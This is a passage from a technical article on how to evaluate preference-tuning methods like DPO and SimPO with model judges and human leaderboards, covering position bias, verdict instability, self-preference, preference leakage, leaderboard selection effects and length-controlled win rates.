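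"Mid-ranking" depends on which models are in the comparison. For two tunings of a 7B model, a good baseline is another model of about the same quality. The checkpoint they were tuned from is often a good choice, unless the tuned models beat it nearly every time. A small pilot is enough to rule out bad candidates. With three models and 10 prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could predict fairly well which baselines would be informative on the full set.

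### When preferences run in a circle

Comparing two methods through a baseline assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, A also beats B. This can fail even if the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose a test has equal numbers of coding, letter-writing and factual prompts, and the judge ranks three models differently on each kind:

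| Prompts | Judge's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Letters | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Facts | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Suppose model A beats model B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats model C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. If C is the baseline, B's win rate is 67% and A's is 33%. A paper that reported only these two numbers would rank B above A, although the judge usually prefers A's answers to B's.

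Judges can also contradict themselves on a single prompt, preferring model A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for this on AlpacaEval with four sets of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were circular on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and the rate was highest when all three models were about equally good, as is usual when comparing tuning methods. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23% in all four sets.

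Cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to be rare in overall win rates. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in all pairs, in both answer orders, and found none. But the win rates weren't perfectly consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. With 805 prompts, a gap of 4 points could be chance.

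They also ranked the 20 models 20 times, with a different baseline each time, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. Some of this movement must come from noise between nearly equal models, so it overstates the effect of intransitive preferences. Whatever the cause, a one-place lead on a leaderboard may disappear with another baseline.

### Comparing the two methods directly

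The simplest way to test whether SimPO beats DPO is to have the judge compare their answers directly. This avoids assuming transitivity and takes half as many judgments per prompt as comparing each with a third model.

Comparing models A and B directly is also more precise than comparing each with an outside baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A to B on 55% of 500 prompts. That lead of 5 points over an even split has a standard error of 2.2 points. If A scores 55% and B scores 50% against an outside baseline, the lead is again 5 points, but its standard error is 3.2 points if the two scores are independent. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the true standard error somewhat smaller, but the indirect comparison still requires 1,000 judgments and will often give a less certain answer.

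A direct comparison of two tuned models, A and B, can't show whether tuning helped, since A could beat B when both are worse than the starting checkpoint. The comparison should therefore include the starting checkpoint as a third model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are up to three models, because comparing three models in pairs requires the same number of comparisons as testing each against an outside baseline. With more models, they suggest comparing only the pairs that matter to the paper's claims and using a shared baseline for full rankings.

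Xu and colleagues prefer a round-robin tournament for full rankings. With length control, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, a small gain for 190 pairings among 20 models. They also designed a tournament that is nearly as accurate but compares a new model with only about five well-chosen opponents on a leaderboard of that size.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

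The usual argument for trusting an automatic chat benchmark is that it ranks models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94 for the raw win rate. (The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it isn't significant at the 5% level.) They calculated the correlation over 38 models that differ widely. Scores on AlpacaEval's leaderboard run from 2.6% for Alpaca 7B to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order.

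The formula shows how little the correlation depends on close pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings of $n$ models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a benchmark swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down to 37th and 38th. It ranks all 19 of these pairs in the wrong order, but every $d_i^2$ is 1, so the sum is 38 and $\rho$ is 0.996. A benchmark could therefore have a $\rho$ above 0.98 and still rank the wrong model higher in the close comparisons that a paper on tuning methods needs.

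Model judges agree less with human rankings when the models being ranked are closer in quality. Lushtaku and colleagues took the 20 models with the most votes in a recent Chatbot Arena dataset, most of them strong. Seven judge models with their standard prompt reached correlations of only 0.67 to 0.78 with the human ranking. With 20 models, these figures are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the highest runs from 0.47 to 0.92. In the Arena-Hard experiment of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair of models directly and still disagreed with human voters about which was better in about a quarter of the pairs.

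Lushtaku and colleagues also estimated Chatbot Arena ratings with a judge instead of voters, and their best method was off by 54 points on average. A 54-point lead means an expected win rate of 58%, which would be a good result for a new tuning method. That error is small enough to place an unknown model roughly on the scale, but it could easily hide the gap between DPO and SimPO.

Comparing two tunings of one model poses another problem, because they share the model's knowledge and most of its abilities. Tuning most easily changes the style of the answers, and a judge's preferences about style may differ from people's. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature such as length can predict human preferences well at first and stop doing so once developers optimize for it. Testing the benchmark on dozens of models from different companies can't show whether it would still match human preferences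 after such optimization. A better check would be to collect human votes on pairs of answers from the two tuned models.

### The case of Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO

Meng and colleagues' best model shows how far a judge and human voters can diverge. They tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO, using preference pairs labelled by a stronger reward model than the one in their main experiments. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. The baseline was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The April 2024 version, a far larger model than Gemma-2-9B-it, scored 55.0% against it.

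The tuned model ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena in September 2024. If voters had shared the judge's preferences, a 72.4% win rate would have put it about 170 rating points above the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with 24 models ranking higher. Controlling for length evidently didn't remove this discrepancy, but the judge may not be the only cause, because AlpacaEval's prompts differ from those that Arena's visitors write.

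The original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th, and tuning with SimPO moved it up 11 places, to first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Part of the gain therefore reflected the preferences of human voters. The result supports preference tuning in general more than SimPO in particular, because the comparison doesn't include a version of the same model tuned with DPO, which voters might have liked just as much.

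### Choosing the best score on a human leaderboard

Human votes avoid the biases of a model judge, but developers can still choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. A provider could see how all its variants scored and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are also on the leaderboard.

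Part of the advantage of choosing the best variant is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points, so its standard error was about 11. If 27 identical variants had ratings this noisy, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high on average.

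In its published reply, Arena correctly called the difference between the two copies ordinary statistical noise, but a provider that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. Arena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues give the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and the gain depends on how much they assumed the variants differ. Arena estimates the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it shrinks further as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible, since more votes make each rating less noisy.

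Testing many variants also helps because some really do appeal more to voters, and new votes don't remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model and got scores of 1059 and 1097. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the goal is to find a model that people like, but it is a problem for comparing methods, because a company with 27 variants has searched far more than one with a single variant. Arena says that every provider may test several variants, but Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs in the three months they monitored.

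The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one people can download, as happened with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's policy of April 2026 requires a provider to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the model isn't public within two weeks of its score, Arena takes it off the leaderboard.

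Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and isn't the same as Chatbot Arena, so the experiment doesn't show that human ratings would rise as much. But papers on preference tuning often report Arena-Hard scores, and the benchmark's prompts come from Chatbot Arena. A team that adds Arena conversations to its preference pairs could double its Arena-Hard score without changing its tuning method.

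## Running the judge: answer order, repeated verdicts and choice of model

The same two answers can get a different verdict if the experimenter swaps their order, repeats the call or uses another judge. These effects are unrelated to the tuning methods, but they can change a win rate by more than the gap between two methods. Answer order is the easiest to deal with, while a judge's bias toward certain models' writing is much harder to remove.

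### One judging call

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They told each judge to be impartial, gave it the user's request and the two answers under the headings Response A and Response B, and asked, "Which response better serves the user's request?" The judge wrote up to three sentences of justification, then its verdict (A, B or tie) on a final line. A program read only that line.

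If the judge runs out of tokens before writing that line, there is no verdict. Han and Kim first allowed 300 tokens, which cut off some responses, and then raised the limit to at least 1,024. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lost about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts in a pilot, apparently because the judge sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. Forcing the output into two fixed fields, an explanation and then a verdict, removed nearly all of these failures. Missing verdicts do the most harm when they are more common for some kinds of answers than others. For example, if a judge fails mostly on long answers, dropping those prompts changes the score of any method that tends to write long answers.

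A paper should give the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the temperature, the output limit, and the rules for ties and missing verdicts. It should also give the reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning the judge may do before it answers. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, and its verdicts matched human votes far less often than the other judges' did. They can't tell whether the model or the setting caused this. Temperature can no longer always be set, since three of their five judges didn't accept a value for it.

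### Swapping the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, the experimenter judges every pair twice, once in each order. Here is an invented result for 100 prompts:

| Judge's choice in the two orders | Prompts | Wins for A when A comes first | Wins for A when B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 40 | 40 | 40 |
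| B both times | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever comes first | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Whichever comes second | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 45 |

An experimenter who always put A first would report a win rate of 65% for A. Always putting B first would lower A's win rate to 45% and make B the winner. The average over both orders is 55%.

The judge contradicted itself on 30 prompts, choosing the answer shown first on 25 of them and the answer shown second on 5. Random variation in its verdicts can also cause contradictions, but it would split them about evenly between the two positions. A split of 25 to 5 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so this judge clearly favors the first answer.

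Swapping the answer order removes the average advantage of a position, but it can't show which answer the judge prefers when its two verdicts contradict each other. Each of the 30 prompts where this happens counts as half a win for each method, which pulls the score towards 50%. Leaving them out would give A 40 wins out of 70, or 57%. Scoring rules also differ for prompts where the judge picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other. Han and Kim count this as a tie, plain averaging gives A three-quarters of a win, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, count it as a full win. Any of these rules is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the scores.

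Putting the answers in random order also removes the bias on average, with half the calls. In the example, the standard error would be 5.0 points with one random order per prompt and 4.2 points with both orders, but 200 prompts in random order would give 3.5 points for the same 200 calls. So if more prompts are available, it's better to add them than to judge each prompt in both orders. Most chat benchmarks have a fixed set of prompts, and then using both orders is worth the extra calls. Han and Kim paid about $157 for 60,000 verdicts, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, mostly from small models.

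Current judges still give contradictory verdicts fairly often. The table gives Han and Kim's results in percent. For the last column, they judged 500 of the pairs in both orders three times and counted how often the combined result was the same each time.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same result in three repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
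| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5 | 80.7 |

Flash-Lite's verdicts never changed when the same comparison was repeated, so its 14% contradiction rate must come from the order of the answers. For Opus 5.5, much of the disagreement between orders could be ordinary variation between runs.

The direction of the bias can differ between studies of the same model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged summaries and chose the second answer in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An experimenter therefore can't look up a judge's bias in another paper and subtract it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided count in *BayesJudge*, choosing the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for one.

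### Asking the same judge again

Ayyagari tested whether a judge with a fixed version and a temperature of 0 always returns the same verdict, as many experimenters assume. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all running on Google's cloud platform. Ten models answered the prompts of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench once. Each judge then evaluated these saved answers ten times, except that Sonnet 4.6 didn't finish AlpacaEval 2.

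Ayyagari's flip rate is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. For Gemini on Arena-Hard it was 4.9%. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the answer pairs, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. If the verdicts on a pair of answers split seven to three over ten runs, the flip rate for that pair is 47%, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree.

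Sonnet 4.5 had a flip rate about 40 times that of Haiku 4.5, at 5.2% versus 0.13% on Arena-Hard and 9.7% versus 0.24% on AlpacaEval. Cloud services process many requests together, and small rounding differences between batches can change a close verdict. Ayyagari suspects this and similar causes but couldn't test them from outside the services.

Haiku's near-perfect consistency is somewhat suspect. Ayyagari didn't turn off caching, so the platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of computing a new one. In Han and Kim's experiment, Haiku's result changed at least once in three repeats on 5.8% of pairs, which implies a flip rate of about 2% per call, some 15 times Ayyagari's figure. Han and Kim's pairs may have been closer in quality, since most of Ayyagari's models easily beat Arena-Hard's old baseline. Either way, two tunings of the same checkpoint will produce many close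 pairs, so their flip rate is likely to be nearer the higher figure.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the second answer would have a flip rate of zero. In Ayyagari's main experiment, the baseline's answer always came first, so any position bias affects the win rates without showing up as instability.

The effect of flips on an overall win rate is fairly small. If verdicts flip only between a win and a loss, a flip rate $f$ over $n$ prompts adds a standard error of

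$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}.$$

With Gemini's 4.9% and 500 prompts, this is 0.7 points. Which 500 prompts are sampled contributes about three times as much, or about 2.2 points for a win rate near 50%.

The leaderboards followed the same pattern. In each judge's repeated runs, no model's win rate against the baseline crossed 50%, and the top model never changed. Gemini's top three and top five also stayed the same, although Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval, swapped places in four of its ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a few flipped verdicts were enough to reverse their order.

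Ayyagari also tested whether each model on Gemini's Arena-Hard leaderboard was reliably ahead of the next one down. Six of the nine neighboring pairs failed the test, and the same number would have failed with a perfectly consistent judge, because 500 prompts are too few to separate them. Across all the judges and both pairwise benchmarks, judge instability added at most one failure.

Running each judge at least five times, as Ayyagari recommends, seems a poor use of money for a single comparison. Five runs would cost five times as much as one and cut Gemini's total standard error only from about 2.24 points to 2.15. Repeating a random sample of 100 pairs is enough to show whether the judge's verdicts are unusually erratic, and the rest of the budget can go to new prompts.

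### When one answer is objectively right

Some chat prompts have a right answer, and a judge may fail to pick it. JudgeBench tests this with 350 pairs of answers. Tan and colleagues took hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The benchmark presents each pair in both orders and gives no credit if the judge's two verdicts conflict.

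With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, 80.9%. A judge that guessed afresh in each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. The low scores of some specialized judges, such as PandaLM's 13.1%, are probably due more to contradictory verdicts than to a preference for wrong answers.

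The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so current judges would almost certainly do better. The results are still useful for showing the effect of reasoning effort, since o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, ten points less than at high effort. That is a good reason to report the effort setting.

Overall, models were about as good at judging these questions as at solving them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions. It was more accurate at judging than at solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%), but less accurate in coding (59.5% against 73.8%). A judge for a benchmark with many technical prompts should therefore be able to answer most of them.

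### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. A high rate of choosing its own answers doesn't prove self-preference, since those answers may be better. Arena (2026) reported that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than human voters preferred those responses.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate bias from quality with a regression. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models rated all the answers too. Leaving out the terms for differences between judges and between qualities, the regression is

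$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error},$$

where $\tilde{S}$ is the judge's rating and $S$ is the average human rating. Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for other models from the same family.

Suppose $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, and people rate the judge's own answer 0.7 and an unrelated model's answer 0.5. The judge then gives these answers 0.81 and 0.40. Of the 0.41 gap, 0.16 comes from the difference in quality and 0.25 from self-preference.

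GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from their own model families. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. Most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so the differences between models were small. The biases were small too, but a typical one was about as large as the 0.02 gap that could separate GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

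Noise in the human ratings is this method's weak point. Suppose a judge has no bias, its answers really are 0.10 better than the others, and half the variation in human ratings is noise. The regression will then underestimate how closely the judge follows quality and produce a self-preference estimate of 0.05 when the true value is zero. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that rating noise can inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with those of unrelated models, which is reassuring, though those ratings contain errors too.

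A judge can also choose its own answer because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that when a judge votes for its own answer on a question it gets wrong, it might have found the same mistake just as convincing in another model's answer.

Han and Kim's results suggest that "self-preference" is too simple a label. They measured how much more each judge favored a company's models than human voters did, then compared the figure for the judge's own company with the average for the others. On this measure, Flash-Lite favored Google's models by 19 points and Opus 5.5 favored Anthropic's by 17, but Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, disfavored Anthropic's by 14. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models and favored Anthropic's by 25 points more than voters did. A preference for particular writing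 styles would explain this pattern better than a preference for the judge's own company.

A judge's bias towards a checkpoint's model family largely cancels when the judge directly compares answers from two tunings of that checkpoint, but not when it compares each tuning with an outside baseline. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges other models against its own answers, so self-preference would lower every tested model's win rate. The drop could be smaller for a tuning method that made a model write more like GPT-4 Turbo.

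### When the judge also supplied the training data

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) coined the term for the inflated scores a model receives when its judge also supplied its training data. They note that developers often use GPT-4 both to supply training data and to judge models.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, producing one "student" for each of the three models. The three large models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

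Their leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. Gemini's student then gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, which is the same excess, so the leakage score is 20%.

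For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6%. If the effect is equal for both judges, each gives its own student a win rate of about 62%, so they rank the two students in opposite order. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. Both pairings with a high score included Gemini, so leakage may be less general than the paper suggests.

The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that produced the data. These are averages over the two benchmarks for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

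| Relationship or training method | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6 |
| Judge's fine-tuned student wrote them | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Judge from the same family and series | 8.9 |
| Judge from the same family, older series | 2.8 |
| Judge labeled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2 |

The last row matters most for preference tuning. The model wrote both answers in each pair, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between them, so the training text didn't come from the judge. A score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4% from the two judges. This effect is much smaller than with copied answers, but a gain of 2.6 points is as large as many published differences between tuning methods. The score comes from a single experiment, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and the 2.7% could easily be due to chance.

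Style seems to account for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for one GPT and Gemini pairing fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges didn't need to recognize their students' answers to favor them. GPT-4o, asked to pick out its own student's answer from a pair, was right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was 82% accurate.

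Training DPO and SimPO on the same pairs doesn't fully remove the bias from using a judge related to the labeler. One method may pick up the labeler's preferences more strongly, and a related judge will score this as higher quality. The safest judge comes from a different developer than the models that wrote or labeled the training data.

### What a panel can fix

A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts the experimenter combines, usually by majority vote. It works well against errors that differ from judge to judge. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. A panel also reduces the effect of one judge's favoritism. If one of three judges inflates a method's win rate by 15 points and the others are neutral, the average win rate is 5 points too high.

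If all three judges make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Kohli measured this overlap in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of $k$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

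Han and Kim's five-judge majority didn't beat their best single judges either. On 23 pairs of models with a clear winner among human voters, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each named that winner on 22 and got the same pair wrong. The majority reached a significant result on 21 pairs and was right on 20. Still, someone without human votes wouldn't know which single judge to trust, and a panel protects against picking the worst one. GPT-6 Luna alone reached a significant result on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on only seven.

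Agreement between judges, like that in the Qwen3 settings experiments, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement is more useful, provided the paper reports each judge's result separately, since an averaged score would hide it. Ayyagari drew up 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. In one of the failures, Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked them the other way round. Self-preference is an obvious possible explanation, although some of the answers were cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have treated those differently.

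## Separating quality from length

Preference tuning often changes the length and quality of a model's answers, and a judge may favor longer answers as well as better ones. Researchers can correct a win rate for length, but the correction is uncertain because longer answers often contain more of what the user needs.

### Why tuning changes length

Preference tuning makes answers longer mainly because of the preference data. People tend to prefer longer answers and reward models tend to score them higher, so the chosen answer in a pair is often the longer one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) used ten common reward models to score detailed, ordinary and concise answers from GPT-4. The detailed answers scored highest and the concise ones lowest. A developer who labels pairs with such a reward model therefore trains the new model to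 write longer answers as well as better ones.

DPO can strengthen the effect because its log-ratio $h(y)$ is a sum over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, $h$ increases by 8 for an answer of 400 tokens but only by 4 for one of 200 tokens. The same change per token therefore lowers the loss more when the chosen answer is long. Similarly, reducing the log-probability of each token in a rejected answer lowers the loss more when that answer is long, so DPO favors longer answers only if the chosen ones tend to be longer.

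*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, avoids this by using $h(y)/|y|$, the average per token, in the DPO loss. In the example, both answers then gain 0.02. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that this version of DPO gives more concise answers. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two other remedies. R-DPO adds a length term to the loss, and LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one.

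According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reinforcement learning from preferences and DPO systematically lengthen answers. This is too strong. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives Arena-Hard win rates and mean answer lengths for a dozen tuning methods, each starting from two checkpoints. These are some of the results:

| Method | Win rate from fine-tuned checkpoint (%) | Tokens | Win rate from Instruct checkpoint (%) | Tokens |
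|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 9.9 | 1,254 | 37.6 | 580 |
| CPO | 36.0 | 1,588 | 52.1 | 631 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 921 | 54.0 | 533 |
| SimPO | 47.0 | 796 | 54.9 | 505 |
| AttentionPO | 49.7 | 1,157 | 52.1 | 553 |

DPO and SimPO shortened the answers from both checkpoints. The fine-tuned checkpoint may have written so much because it sometimes failed to stop.

The paper argues that the gains from its own method, AttentionPO, don't come from verbosity, because AttentionPO's answers are no longer than those of the starting checkpoint or the other methods. This is true of the checkpoint, but the paper's token counts show that AttentionPO's answers are 45% longer than SimPO's in the first set of runs. AttentionPO leads SimPO by 2.7 points in those runs, and length could explain that lead.

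### How far length can move a score

Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of response length by changing only the instructions to the tested model. They asked each model to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo with no such instruction. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in percent before and after the length correction.

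| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt shifted GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, far more than the usual gap between two tuning methods. Correcting for length reduced the difference to about 10 points.

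The length correction worked less well for some other models. Scores for the June version of GPT-4 ranged over 12.2 points after the correction, compared with 13.8 before. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity to length relative to the score, and the range shrank more on that basis because GPT-4's controlled scores are higher overall. By their measure, the average variation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. But a developer could raise Claude 2.1's controlled score by 5 points by asking for more detail. Some of that gain may be deserved if the extra detail was useful.

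### The length-controlled win rate

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt. With $\sigma$ as before, the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

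The model term is the general advantage of $m$ over $b$. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients measure how strongly that difficulty affects each model's chances.

The length term divides the difference in length by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences. It doesn't subtract the mean, so zero still means equal length. The function tanh then squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further text barely changes the term. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures the strength of the judge's apparent preference for length, and it can be negative.

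Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, so the corrected score keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate.

To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length term to zero, as if both answers had the same length, and averages the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

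Here is a case without the instruction term. Suppose the model effect $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.6, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. (Real differences vary from prompt to prompt, but using a single value keeps the arithmetic short.) The raw win rate is

$$\sigma(-0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.762) = \sigma(0.257) = 56.4\%,$$

and the controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.2) = 45.0\%$. The model appears to beat the baseline, but the regression predicts that it would lose if both wrote equally long answers.

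Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each prompt using all of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. A team with its own prompts and only three models can't estimate difficulty nearly as well, so it may have to leave out the instruction term, as the example does.

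### What the correction can get wrong

The regression estimates the length effect by checking whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. But a model may write more on some prompts because it has more useful content to give. If a user asks for ten examples, an answer that gives all ten is longer than one that gives four, and it wins because it is more complete. The regression counts this difference as an effect of length, so the correction removes some real quality.

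Answer length can also correlate with quality across models. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This probably reflects general ability rather than length itself, because GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words. Expert reference answers averaged only 536 words.

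The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose half the answers from the model in the worked example are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and half are two. The formula predicts win rates of 56.4% and 59.3% for the two groups. A regression with a linear length term instead of tanh could fit both rates exactly but would predict 53.4% at equal length instead of 45.0%. It is impossible to tell from these data which curve is right, because the model never wrote an answer as short as the baseline's. The correction is most reliable when the two models' lengths overlap.

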